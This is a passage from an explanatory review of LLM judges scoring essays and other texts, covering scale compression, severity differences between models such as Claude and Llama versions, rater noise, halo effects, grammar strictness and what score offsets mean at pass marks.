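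These results don't apply to essays. A reference answer shows the judge what full marks look like, and a three-level scale leaves little room for scores to bunch.

### Compression in the essay scores

On the ASAP 2.0 essays, the open-weight models' scores bunched heavily, with 97% at 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. The median model's spread ratio was 0.62. The models gave an average of 2.15 to essays that people scored 1, and an average of 4.00 to essays that people scored 6. People scored only ten essays 6, but the pattern also holds for the 72 essays they scored 5 or 6. The median model matched the human score on only 3% of those.

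A model's average score may not show that it compresses the scale. Kimi-K2.6's average differed from the human average by only 0.01 points, yet it compressed the scale like the other models.

Combining judges doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to make the same errors. The models agreed with one another slightly more (a median QWK of 0.529) than with people (0.481). Taking the median score of the three best models gave 0.594, a little worse than GLM-5.2 alone.

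Many of the shared errors involve essay length. Human scores correlated with length at 0.73, while the models' scores had a median correlation of 0.42. The median model scored the shortest fifth of essays 0.52 points above the human raters and the longest fifth 0.78 points below them. Human raters usually gave long essays high scores and short ones low scores, so a judge that gives length less weight will also produce a narrower range of scores.

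The models aren't clearly wrong about this. A longer essay may develop its argument more fully, or a tired rater may score it higher just for its length. Rangel and Davalos suggest that models less influenced by length may be closer to what the rubric describes. Across the seven essay topics in their data, the models agreed best with people where human scores depended least on length. The median QWK ranged from 0.38 on driverless cars to 0.58 on car-free cities.

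### The slope of judge scores on human scores

When a judge averages 4.00 on essays that human raters scored 6, that average reflects both how narrowly the judge spreads its scores and how often it disagrees with people about which essays are better. A regression line separates these two effects. Its slope is the average rise in the judge's score for each additional point from the human rater.

The slope equals the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the variance of the human scores. The correlation r is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so the covariance is r × SD(judge) × SD(human). Dividing that by the human variance leaves:

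slope = r × SD(judge) / SD(human) = correlation × spread ratio

For the median model, this gives about 0.53 × 0.62 = 0.33, so the judge's score rises by only about one point when the human score rises by three. The figure is approximate because 0.53 is a rank correlation and the formula uses Pearson's. The two medians may also come from different models.

A second human rater would not have a slope of 1 either. If the second rater uses the scale as widely as the first, the spread ratio is 1 and the slope equals the correlation between them. For two raters with the same average and spread, QWK equals Pearson's correlation, so 0.745 is a reasonable estimate of the slope. The table uses both slopes to predict the average score for essays at the two ends of the scale, assuming that the second rater and the judge have the same overall average as the human scores, 2.94.

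| Human score | Predicted from a second human | Predicted from the median judge | Actual average from the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.15 |
| 6 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 4.00 |

The judge's predicted averages are close to the actual ones, so the approximate slope is good enough. The second human also averages below 6 on essays that the first rater gave a 6, because some of them earned it partly through the first rater's generosity, which another rater won't repeat. A second person would therefore also take off roughly 0.8 of the two points that the models take off a human 6.

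The formula also shows that disagreement about the order flattens the slope more than the narrow spread does. The median judge's slope would rise from 0.33 to 0.53 if its scores were spread as widely as human scores, and to 0.62 if it kept its narrow spread but ordered the texts perfectly.

QWK leads to the same conclusion. When two sets of scores have the same average, QWK depends only on the correlation r and the spread ratio s:

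QWK = 2rs / (1 + s²)

With r = 0.53 and s = 0.62 this is 0.47, close to the median of 0.481 that Rangel and Davalos measured. Raising s to 1 increases it only to 0.53. Stretching the scores would therefore leave a typical model far below 0.745, although Rangel and Davalos describe the models' problem as poor calibration to the human scale. The adjustment that did reach human-level agreement also used essay length.

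The slope for predicting human scores from the judge's scores is the correlation divided by the spread ratio, or about 0.85. If a typical model gives one essay a 5 and another a 3, their human scores differ by about 1.7 points on average. A high score from the judge is therefore good evidence of a high human score, but the judge doesn't give high scores to most of the essays that humans rate highly.

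### How much of the flattening is rater noise

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured the slope between two human raters directly. In September 2026 they ran several judges on nine sets of human-scored texts. One set came from ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. Two trained raters had scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, including grammar and vocabulary. The 258 essays in the sample provide 1,548 trait scores.

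The judges included GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Another was Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Jev answered in two question formats, and Rao and Callison-Burch treated each format as a separate judge.

Regressing one human rater's scores on the other's gave a slope of only 0.50. The comparisons in both directions were pooled, so the two sides had exactly the same spread, and the slope fell below 1 only because the raters disagreed. The five judges had slopes between 0.29 and 0.44, with Gemini the highest.

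The judges are probably more than slightly flatter than people. Rao and Callison-Burch compared them with the average of the two ratings, rounded to a whole level, and an average contains less noise than a single rating. They point out that a judge with one rater's noise would have a slope above 0.50 against this target.

As a rough calculation, suppose each rating is the sum of a part both raters share and an independent error of the same size for each rater. A correlation of 0.50 means each part makes up half of the variance. Averaging two ratings halves the error variance, leaving 0.50 of shared variance and 0.25 of error. If a judge's score rose by one level for each level of shared quality, its slope against the average human rating would be 0.50 / 0.75, or about 0.67, ignoring rounding. Random errors by the judge wouldn't change this slope, because they are unrelated to the human scores.

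Noise in the human scores reduces the slope from 1 to about 0.67, and the judges' own behavior accounts for the rest of the drop, to between 0.29 and 0.44. Dividing these slopes by 0.67 corrects for the noise, giving an estimated rise in the judges' scores of 0.43 to 0.66 of a level for each level of real difference in quality. The same correction for ASAP 2.0, where the human scores have a reliability of 0.745, raises the slope from 0.33 to about 0.44. Rater noise therefore explains a large part of the apparent compression in both collections, but in most cases the corrected slope is still well over a third below 1.

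Despite this, the judges ordered the essays sensibly. In one of its two formats, Jev had an average Spearman correlation of 0.481 with the mean of the two ratings, compared with 0.483 between one rater and the other. The comparison favors Jev a little, again because the mean is less noisy than a single rating. Only 13.4% of Jev's scores exactly matched the human label, but adding one level to all of them raised this to 50.4%, compared with 51.4% for a human rater.

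These five judges' scores bunched toward the low end of the scale, not the middle, so they were severe as well as compressed. Human raters placed 25.4% of their individual ratings at levels 4 and 5, while none of the judges placed more than 4.2% there. Human raters gave a 1 in only 11 of 3,096 ratings, while Luna did so in 376 of 1,548. The common description of LLM judges as avoiding both extremes does not fit this case.

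### Ten points, three groups

Scores can also cover a wide range without carrying much information. *ELITR-Bench* (Thonet, Rozen and Besacier, 2024) used GPT-4 to score language models' answers to questions about meeting transcripts on a 10-point scale. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (Perez Tapia, Liu and Xue, 2026) reports that comparing these scores with human scores showed only three distinct groups: 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10.

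Within a group, the exact score was a poor guide to which answer people would prefer. Answers that scored 6 and 9 fell in the same group, so half the scale amounted to a single level. Stretching the scores can't fix this lack of resolution.

Perez Tapia and colleagues took the finding as a reason to use a scale of 0, 1 and 2 in their own experiment, but it doesn't necessarily justify that choice. Stureborg and colleagues found that GPT-4 ordered summaries better with ten scores than with five, which is compatible with the ELITR-Bench result. A ten-point scale lets the judge give borderline texts intermediate scores, and small differences within a group can improve the overall ordering of many texts even when they are too unreliable to rank two of them. The ELITR-Bench result is better evidence against relying on a one-point difference than against using a ten-point scale. It also comes from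 a single judge that newer models have long surpassed.

### Clock drawings and the ends of the scale

Most collections of essays have few very good or very bad texts, so a judge that keeps its scores near the middle is rarely far off. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, removed this advantage in a medical task. In the Clock Drawing Test, which helps doctors screen for cognitive impairment, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and the drawing is scored from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The test set had 100 drawings for each score except 0, which had 97.

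GPT-5 came within one point of the reference score on 92% of the drawings, about as often as the best image model trained specifically for the task (91%). But GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a reference score of 0. Of the 100 drawings with a reference score of 5, it scored 60 as a 4 and 22 as a 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to only 3 of those 100. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern on a second set of 386 drawings from Thailand.

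Some of this bunching would happen with any imperfect judge, because a 0 can only be misjudged upward and a 5 only downward. The trained image model has the same limit, so it is a fairer baseline. GPT-5 compressed the scale more than the trained model did, but not by much. Errors toward the middle of the scale made up 34.0% of GPT-5's scores and 25.6% of the trained model's, and the two models' slopes differed by only 0.049 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.096).

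Zhang and colleagues then tried two changes to GPT-5's prompt. One added 30 scored example drawings, five for each level. The other removed all medical language and presented the task as a check of image quality, in case the medical setting was making the model cautious.

| Prompt | Average error | 0s scored correctly | 5s scored correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| Rubric and 30 examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
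| Rubric without medical language | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

The examples helped a lot at the top of the scale and only slightly at the bottom. Removing the medical language made the scores worse overall and nearly eliminated 5s. The experiment involved images, so the percentages can't be used as precise estimates for writing, but the same two changes are easy to try on an essay prompt.

### Is the judge hedging?

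One explanation for compression is that an uncertain judge moves each score toward the average, which is the best way to keep squared errors small. The ideal ratio of the spread of the judge's scores to the spread of the true scores equals the correlation between them. A judge with a correlation of 1 should spread its scores as widely as the true scores, and one with a correlation of 0 should give every text the same score.

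For the median model on ASAP 2.0, the ideal ratio was 0.53 and the actual ratio was 0.62, so by this standard the model spread its scores slightly too widely for how well it ordered the essays. These numbers are consistent with hedging but don't prove it, because a judge could reach the same ratio for another reason. Neither Rangel and Davalos nor Zhang and colleagues measured whether a model gives scores closer to the middle on the texts it is least certain about.

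The clock drawings offer some indirect support. GPT-5 gave 26 of the drawings with a reference score of 4 a score of 5, but did so for only 22 of the drawings with a reference score of 5. It apparently couldn't tell the two groups apart with the rubric alone, which made 4 the safer score. Zhang and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that the model can recognize what deserves a 5 but avoids giving it. That reading seems less natural, because a judge that was merely reluctant would still give more 5s to the better drawings.

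Another version of the explanation is that the judge is reluctant to upset anyone or make a serious judgment, but the evidence for this is weak. Removing the medical language should have reduced such caution, but it had the opposite effect at the top of the scale. In *MAGIC*, Jordan, Yin and colleagues (2025) told their judges that a low score does no harm to the student and that an accurate one helps. The judges marked 48 practice essays for the GRE, an American exam for graduate school applicants, on five traits from 0 to 6. The trait scores from Gemma 3 12B still clustered near the middle, while human scores covered the whole range. The researchers didn't test a prompt without the reassurance, so it may have helped somewhat, but it didn't solve the problem.

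### No other texts to compare with

In single-text scoring, the judge has to decide how good a 5 must be without seeing the other texts, whereas a teacher marking a pile of essays soon learns what a typical one looks like.

For the clock drawings, adding 30 scored examples while keeping the rubric and model the same raised the share of correctly scored 5s from 22% to 52%. The lack of examples was therefore one cause of the bunching, at least in this task. There were other causes, since nearly half of the 5s still received a lower score and most of the 0s received a higher one.

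For text, the evidence is only suggestive. Rao and Callison-Burch had judges rate how engaging chatbot replies were on a three-level scale, using identical wording for two collections of conversations, PersonaChat and Topical-Chat. Human raters gave the top level 59.4% of the time on PersonaChat and 34.7% of the time on Topical-Chat. On average, Jev and the three LLM judges scored 0.73 to 1.03 levels below the human raters on PersonaChat, but at most 0.31 levels below them on Topical-Chat.

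Rao and Callison-Burch think that the human raters compared each reply with others from the same collection, so an adequate reply in a dull collection would seem interesting. A judge that sees one reply at a time can't make that comparison. But the collections differ in other ways, since replies in Topical-Chat draw on supplied facts and the rubric's top level specifically mentions interesting facts. The contrast also concerns average scores more than spread, so this explanation is still a conjecture when applied to writing.

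### Vague descriptions of the levels

Rubrics often separate levels with words such as "some" and "many", which mean different things to different readers. The ELLIPSE rubric separates its grammar levels this way, from errors "throughout" to "few or no errors". For cohesion (how well the ideas connect), it names features a reader can look for, such as transitional words.

Jev and the LLM judges matched the human scores much better on cohesion than on grammar. On cohesion, they gave exactly the same score 36–45% of the time, about the same as a human rater at 45%. On grammar, they did so only 0.4–19% of the time, compared with 50% for a human rater. This seems to strongly support the idea that vague wording compresses scores.

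Averaged over the five judges, the slope was 0.34 for both cohesion and grammar. The judges compressed both traits to the same degree, but how far they scored below the human raters differed between the two. On this evidence, vague wording may explain why judges are too strict on some traits, but not why their scores bunch together. Six traits are too few to settle the matter, and nobody tested whether rewriting the grammar levels would change the scores.

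The clock rubric is also vague where GPT-5 made many of its errors, describing a 4 as "reasonably accurate" and a 5 as an accurate depiction. But its distinction between "moderately" and "mildly" distorted drawings is just as vague, and Zhang and colleagues found smaller and more balanced errors there. Rangel and Davalos suggest that rubrics help the judge least at the extremes, which is plausible but untested. The idea that vague wording plays a role is a conjecture, and the one direct comparison of slopes counts against it.

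### Number habits and training

A judge's preference for certain numbers could also contribute to bunching. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbering of rubrics so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, but kept the descriptions the same. In 30 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, reversing the scale changed clearly more scores than repeating the original prompt did. For example, GPT-4o mini gave news summaries the same score 90% of the time when the prompt was repeated, but an equivalent score only 65% of the time when the scale was reversed.

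The experiment shows that the numbers themselves influence the scores. It can't show whether judges favor the middle number, because a 3 on a five-point scale is still a 3 after the reversal. It is therefore an open question whether number habits cause scores to bunch toward the center.

Zhang and colleagues hypothesize a deeper cause, which they did not test. People tend to avoid the ends of rating scales, and language models may have learned to do the same through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains models on human preferences between answers.

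Rangel and Davalos found score compression in every model family, size and version they tried, and they conclude that a single training procedure is unlikely to be responsible. That would rule out a cause specific to one developer, but not a method that most developers share, such as preference training. Comparing scores from the same model before and after preference training would be a direct test.

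There is better evidence that training on human ratings can change where a judge places its scores. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Perplexity's Decider, a version of the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B trained on a large collection of classification tasks, including one set of human ratings of chatbot answers. Given the same ELLIPSE rubric as the other judges and no examples, it matched the human label 51.0% of the time in one format, almost exactly as often as a human rater did. None of its disclosed training sources includes the ELLIPSE essays, and Rao and Callison-Burch have no explanation for the result. Even so, the Decider gave only 10.8% of its scores at levels 4 and 5, less than half the human share.

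## Whether LLM judges are stricter than people

Almost every judge compresses the scale, but two studies from 2024 disagree on whether judges also score lower than people on average. Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, had ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama score essays from ASAP, an older collection of American school essays. Both models generally gave lower scores than the human raters, and ChatGPT was the harsher of the two. In *Can AI grade your essays?* (2024), GPT models gave higher average ratings than teachers on every criterion. Neither study shows whether the models, the essays or the human raters caused the difference.

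### Every judge, every essay

A low average score can mean that the rater is strict or that the texts are weak. If one teacher's essays average 3 and another's average 4, the first teacher may be harsher or may have worse essays. A crossed design, in which every rater scores every text, removes this ambiguity, because any difference between the averages must then come from the raters.

Sunkavalli used this design in August 2026 for the most thorough test of LLM judges' severity so far. Twelve judges from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. ENEM essays are marked on five competencies, each from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, for a maximum total of 1,000. All the judges but Claude Sonnet 4, whose provider restricted access partway through the study, also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP. Each judge scored each essay at least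 three times.

Sunkavalli also pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and tests before collecting the data. This makes it harder to present a chance pattern as a prediction. The 110,571 model calls cost about $460 in total, so a developer could afford a smaller version of the audit.

Most human marking is not crossed, and researchers then use a statistical model to separate severity from quality. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, give a version of the many-facet Rasch model for rating summaries:

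log [P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ(c)

Here θ is the quality of the text and ρ is the severity of the rater. The term δ is how hard it is to score well on the trait being scored, such as coherence, and τ(c) is how hard it is to get from score c to the next one up.

Suppose θ − δ − τ(c) is 1 for some text. A rater with a severity of 0 is then about 2.7 (e¹) times as likely to give the higher of the two scores as the lower one. A rater with a severity of 1 is equally likely to give the same text either score.

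When every judge scores every item, the Rasch model is hardly necessary. Sunkavalli got the same ranking of judges by severity from the Rasch model and from plain averages.

Removing severity doesn't make judges and people agree about quality. Cong and colleagues fitted the model separately to eight human raters and 17 open-weight judges of the same 1,600 news summaries, and the two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. The correlation rose to 0.69 when they compared just the three expert raters with the seven largest judges.

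### A 219-point spread

The table shows how far each judge's average was from the human average. The last column gives this difference as a share of the scale, averaged over four sets of ASAP essays.

| Judge | ENEM, points out of 1,000 | Correlation with human ENEM scores | ASAP, % of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | −21.1 |
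| Qwen3-32B | −55 | 0.49 | −16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | −21.7 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | −16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | −17.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | −17.8 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | −21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | −18.4 |

The most lenient and most severe judges were 219 points apart on the ENEM essays. That is about 44 points per competency, or slightly more than one rubric level. The correlations, by contrast, all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had a correlation of 0.53, although their averages differed by 149 points.

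Trained human raters differ from each other in severity far less than LLM judges do. On each ASAP set, the two human raters' average scores were about 1% of the scale apart, while the eleven judges' averages covered 15–33% of it. Eleven raters will naturally cover a wider range than two, but the standard deviation of the judges' severity was still 8 to 15 times the figure implied by the human pair.

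These results suggest that LLM judges are stricter than people. Eleven of the twelve judges scored below the human reference on the ENEM essays, and all eleven did so on ASAP. On the ASAP set with a 1–6 scale, the judges averaged about 1.2 points below the human raters.

The ASAP comparison is the stronger evidence because two trained raters scored each essay. The Portuguese scores come from websites where students submit practice essays, and nobody recorded who marked them. If those markers were generous, every LLM judge would look too strict. That wouldn't affect the 219-point spread, which compares the judges with one another.

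A judge's severity on one set of essays poorly predicted its severity on the other. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient judge in Portuguese, but in English its scores were lower than people's by 19% of the scale. Rewording the English rubric also changed the judges' order of severity considerably. The Kendall correlation between the two orders was 0.56, compared with 0.89 when the Portuguese rubric was reworded.

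The tendency of LLM judges to score lower than people is much weaker on other English essays. On the newer ASAP 2.0 collection, Rangel and Davalos found that the average scores of 18 open-weight models differed from the human average by −0.49 to +0.28 points on the 1–6 scale, with 12 models below it.

### Harsh on strong essays, generous to weak ones

A judge's average severity can hide large differences between weak and strong essays. On the ENEM essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Some of this pattern comes from noise in the human scores, as it did on ASAP 2.0.

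Sunkavalli checked for this on ASAP by grouping essays according to the first rater's score and comparing the judges with the second rater, whose errors are independent of the grouping. On two of the four sets, all eleven judges still became stricter as quality rose. This compression disappeared on a third set and reversed on the fourth, which contains long narrative essays.

Both forms of conservatism, lower average marks and avoidance of extreme marks, appear together in university marking. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. On the 608 assignments set aside for testing, each model's average was below the human average at every university, by 0.8 to 4.2 points out of 100. But the models' marks averaged 11.6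 points above the human marks for work that people had marked below 50, and 11.9 points below them for first-class work (70 or above).

The models tended to mark higher than people when the human mark was below about 60, and lower when it was above that. The average human mark at the three universities was between 62 and 68, so some of the models' average strictness comes from this compression of the marks combined with a fairly strong group of students. Each assignment had only one official mark, so Corsi and colleagues could not separate the models' errors from noise in the human marking.

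The researchers also told the models to avoid clustering their marks in the middle of the scale. The instruction improved no model's accuracy, and it made Claude and GPT slightly stricter, lowering their average marks by another 0.3 and 0.2 points respectively.

### New versions, and two hypotheses that failed

A judge's severity can change when its developer releases a new version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the ENEM essays, and the scores in every pair differed by more than chance would explain. Three of the newer models gave lower scores than the older ones: Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points below Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick was 71 below Llama 3.3, and Opus 4.6 was 19 below Opus 4.5. The other two gave higher scores, with Nova 2 Lite 125 points above Nova Lite and Sonnet 4.5 45 points above Sonnet 4.

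Newer versions were stricter in three cases and more lenient in two. Successive versions of Sonnet moved in opposite directions. All the judges ran on a hosted service, so changes in the software around a model may explain some of the difference.

QWK clearly changed in four of the five pairs, and the result for the fifth was inconclusive. Sunkavalli had predicted that such changes would shift severity but leave QWK the same. Rechecking a judge's agreement with human scores on a fixed set of essays can therefore reveal a change. Tracking the judge's average score is still better, because it also shows the direction and size of the shift.

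The other failed hypothesis was that correcting for severity could change which judge looks best, since QWK penalizes judges for being too harsh or too lenient. When Sunkavalli made this correction, 16 pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap was between judges only 0.029 apart in QWK, and chance alone could produce differences of up to about 0.107. The test was too weak to rule out small effects, so it shows only that severity did not cause any large reversals.

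### Repeating a score does not correct it

The judges were consistent, as Sunkavalli predicted, but averaging three runs did not make them as accurate as a trained person, which Sunkavalli had also expected it to do.

Sunkavalli measured accuracy by root mean squared error, a typical error size that gives large errors extra weight. For each ASAP set, Sunkavalli compared the best judge's error with the root mean squared difference between the two human raters.

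| ASAP set | Best judge, average of three runs | One human rater against the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 3.54 | 1.88 |
| 8 | 2.63 | 2.74 |

The sets use different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. The best judge did better than the human benchmark on one set and worse on three.

Averaging more runs from the same judge helps little because it reduces only the differences between runs, which made up 7.8% of the total variance in the ENEM scores. Differences in the judges' average severity made up 16.7%, and judges' disagreements about particular essays made up a further 14.3%.

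Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an error of 243 points after three runs. If its scores varied between runs as much as the average judge's, its error would be about 246 points with one run and about 242 with unlimited runs. Most of the error arises because its scores are 189 points too low on average, and every run repeats that.

Corsi and colleagues found the same with newer models, whose five repeated marks for each assignment were almost identical at a temperature of zero (intraclass correlations of 0.968 to 0.999). The three models' errors were also strongly correlated with one another, even after adjusting for the human mark, so a second model is not a dependable check either.

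### The unsettled question of halo

Halo occurs when a rater's overall impression of an essay influences its scores for separate competencies. Good writers are often good at several things, so a high correlation between those scores doesn't prove halo. Sunkavalli therefore used the Rasch model to predict each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty, then subtracted the predictions from the actual scores. Halo is measured as the correlation between these differences across competencies. It is high if a judge that scores an essay's grammar higher than predicted also tends to score its argument higher than predicted.

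The planned test compared LLM judges on the Portuguese essays with human raters on two ASAP sets that have separate trait scores. The judges averaged 0.264 and the human raters 0.148. The difference of 0.116 narrowly passed the threshold of 0.10 that Sunkavalli had set in advance, but it could have come from the different languages and rubrics.

In a follow-up, the judges scored the same traits of the same ASAP essays as the human raters, and the result reversed. On one set, the median judge's halo was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59.

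The human figures had also changed a great deal from an analysis without the judges, in which the same people's halo ranged from 0.00 to 0.26. A measure that depends so heavily on who else is in the analysis can't show whether judges or people have more halo, and Sunkavalli considers the question open.

Scoring each trait in a separate call can reduce a judge's halo. When six of the cheaper judges scored the ENEM competencies this way, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. This fits what Stureborg and colleagues found when GPT-4 scored several qualities in one output. Separate calls make the trait scores more independent, but not necessarily more accurate.

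### Grammar and conventions

LLM judges are most clearly stricter than people when they score correct language. Kucia and colleagues tested five open-weight models from the Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss families on ASAP 2.0 and two collections of essays by learners of English, ELLIPSE and DREsS. They used one prompt that only named the traits and another that gave the full rubric. In all 30 combinations of model, collection and prompt, the model's average score for correct language was below the human score.

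The next table gives the average difference for the best-performing model, Llama 3.1 70B. Both learner collections use a 1–5 scale.

| Collection and trait | Trait name only | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE: conventions | −1.05 | −1.03 |
| ELLIPSE: grammar | −1.04 | −0.95 |
| ELLIPSE: phraseology | −0.74 | −1.07 |
| ELLIPSE: vocabulary | −0.55 | −0.67 |
| ELLIPSE: syntax | −0.48 | −0.73 |
| ELLIPSE: cohesion | −0.12 | −0.55 |
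| DREsS: language | −0.50 | −0.62 |
| DREsS: organization | −0.24 | −0.40 |
| DREsS: content | +0.18 | +0.02 |

With the shorter prompt, the model scored grammar and conventions (including spelling and punctuation) about a point lower than people did, but its scores for cohesion and content were close to theirs. Rao and Callison-Burch found the same contrast with newer judges.

One likely reason is that people forgive mistakes when they can follow the argument. Kundu and Barbosa found that human graders tended to give higher grades to longer essays with more connecting words, regardless of spelling and grammar mistakes. The models detected those mistakes reliably and seemed to take off points for them. Kucia and colleagues add that their prompts didn't mention the writer's age or first language, so the models may have applied the standard of an educated native speaker. They didn't test this,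 but it would be simple to do by adding a sentence about the writer to the prompt.

LLM judges may also mark down phrasing that isn't exactly wrong. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen 2.5 72B consistently gave essays with informal or non-native phrasing lower scores than human graders did. But Qwen and a Llama model both gave most mathematics answers near-perfect scores, whatever their style.

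### How the wording of the task moves the average

The full rubric brought Llama 3.1 70B's overall scores on ASAP 2.0 closer to people's, changing the average difference from −0.39 to −0.05. On the separate traits, using the full rubric lowered seven of the nine averages. A detailed rubric can evidently make a judge more lenient in one task and stricter in another.

A model's severity can differ between two prompts that use the same rubric. With the official ASAP 2.0 rubric, gpt-oss-20b scored 1.11 points below people in Kucia and colleagues' experiment but 0.49 below in Rangel and Davalos's. Its agreement with human scores, measured by QWK, was nearly the same in both, at 0.261 and 0.268. The rest of the prompt or the way the model was run is a more likely cause than the choice of essays, because Rangel and Davalos's sample of 1,000 essays had a mix of human scores close to that of the larger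 collection.

The number of scores requested also affects how strict a judge is. Sunkavalli asked eleven judges for a single ENEM score out of 1,000 instead of five separate competency scores. Each judge's average shifted by a different amount, up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores in one direction and up to 0.41 in the other. The larger shift is about 140 points.

### School-leaving essays in Estonia

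Human standards also affect whether a judge looks strict. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on 781 ninth-grade and 764 twelfth-grade essays from a national trial exam in Estonia. Two people had marked each essay on nine criteria worth up to 3 points each, for a maximum of 27. The LLM judges scored each criterion in a separate call.

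In ninth grade, some models scored lower than the human raters and others scored higher. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 3.66 points below the human raters, and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.11 below. GPT-4o averaged 0.46 above, GPT-4.1 averaged 1.71 above, and o4-mini matched the human average. In twelfth grade, both models tested were lenient.

| Average total out of 27 | Grade 9 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|
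| Human raters | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.8 | 18.6 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash was stricter than people in the lower grade but more lenient in the higher one, mainly because the human average fell by more than two points, while the model's rose by less than one. The two rubrics are similar, but human markers expect more abstract argument and greater accuracy from older students. The LLM judges apparently didn't adjust their scoring to match.

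Karjus and colleagues also told GPT-4.1 more firmly not to be lenient with the older students. Its average score fell only from 18.6 to 18.2, still more than four points above the human average.

### Polished essays written by models

The same GPT-4.1 judge gave far higher scores to essays that GPT-4.1 had written. Karjus and colleagues had the model write 20 twelfth-grade essays and then score them with the firmer prompt. Nineteen received the full 27 points and the other received 26.

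This doesn't prove that the scores were too high, because the writing instructions included the grading criteria and no human raters scored the essays for comparison. But the same model wrote and judged the essays, and it may have favored its own style.

People can also score model-written essays highly. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three readers with a university background in Korean scored six student essays and 24 essays by four models on a 100-point rubric. The models' essays averaged 18.35 points higher. Correct spelling and a suitable register (level of formality) accounted for 45% of the gap, and the readers gave every model essay full marks for spelling.

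A judge that takes off many points for language errors will find little to penalize in a model's essay, so the same habit can make it strict with students and lenient with models. LLM judges also tend to give AI-written stories near-perfect scores and to rate research papers more leniently than human reviewers do, so their strictness on school essays is a poor guide to how they score other writing.

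### Are LLM judges conservative?

LLM judges are often conservative with student essays, in the sense that they score lower on average than people do, but this is not a general rule. Most of the judges in these experiments scored below people, and the evidence is strongest for grammar and conventions in essays by English learners. Judges can also be more lenient than people, as with the Estonian essays, and some ASAP 2.0 models scored above the human average while others scored below it. Users also cannot assume that a new model will be as strict as the last one.

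The evidence is more consistent if conservatism means avoiding extreme scores. All 18 open-weight models avoided them on ASAP 2.0, as did all three models at the British universities, although noise in the human scores exaggerates the effect. The main exceptions are the two ASAP sets that don't show this pattern. This is the safer form of conservatism to expect from an untested judge.

### What an offset does at a pass mark

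Suppose a student's ENEM essay deserves 680 points by the human standard and the pass mark is 600. If each judge's error equals its average offset, Llama 3.3 gives the essay 710 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives it 624, so the student passes with either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives it 491, so the student fails. To pass with that judge, a student would need an essay worth 789 by the human standard. A school that updated from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two exams would see many more students fail, even if their writing hadn't changed.

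Real errors vary from essay to essay, but the overall effect is just as serious. With a 600-point pass mark, Nova Lite failed 56% of all the ENEM essays despite human scores high enough to pass. It wrongly passed only 1%. Calibrating the judge with human-scored essays greatly reduces the number of wrongful fails.

Sunkavalli repeated the test on the ASAP set with a 1–6 scale, using a pass mark of 4 and treating the second human rater's scores as correct. The first human rater wrongly failed 4% of the essays. The judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86%, with a median of 66%.

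## Where scores fail on style

LLM judges are asked both to rate how good writing is and to decide whether a text matches a given style, such as that of a particular author. Ratings of quality depend on readers' taste, but matching often has a correct answer, because the author either wrote the text or didn't. Most judges rate quality poorly, while the strongest ones match styles fairly well, so success at one task is little evidence of success at the other.

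### Pairs with few errors to find

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs of texts that were meant to differ only in how well they appealed to readers. Twenty models wrote responses to requests in 51 categories, from poems to product manuals. A filter discarded the roughly 15% of responses that contained factual inconsistencies, had serious grammar mistakes or ignored the request. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 meant original and good enough to publish and 2 meant competent but predictable.

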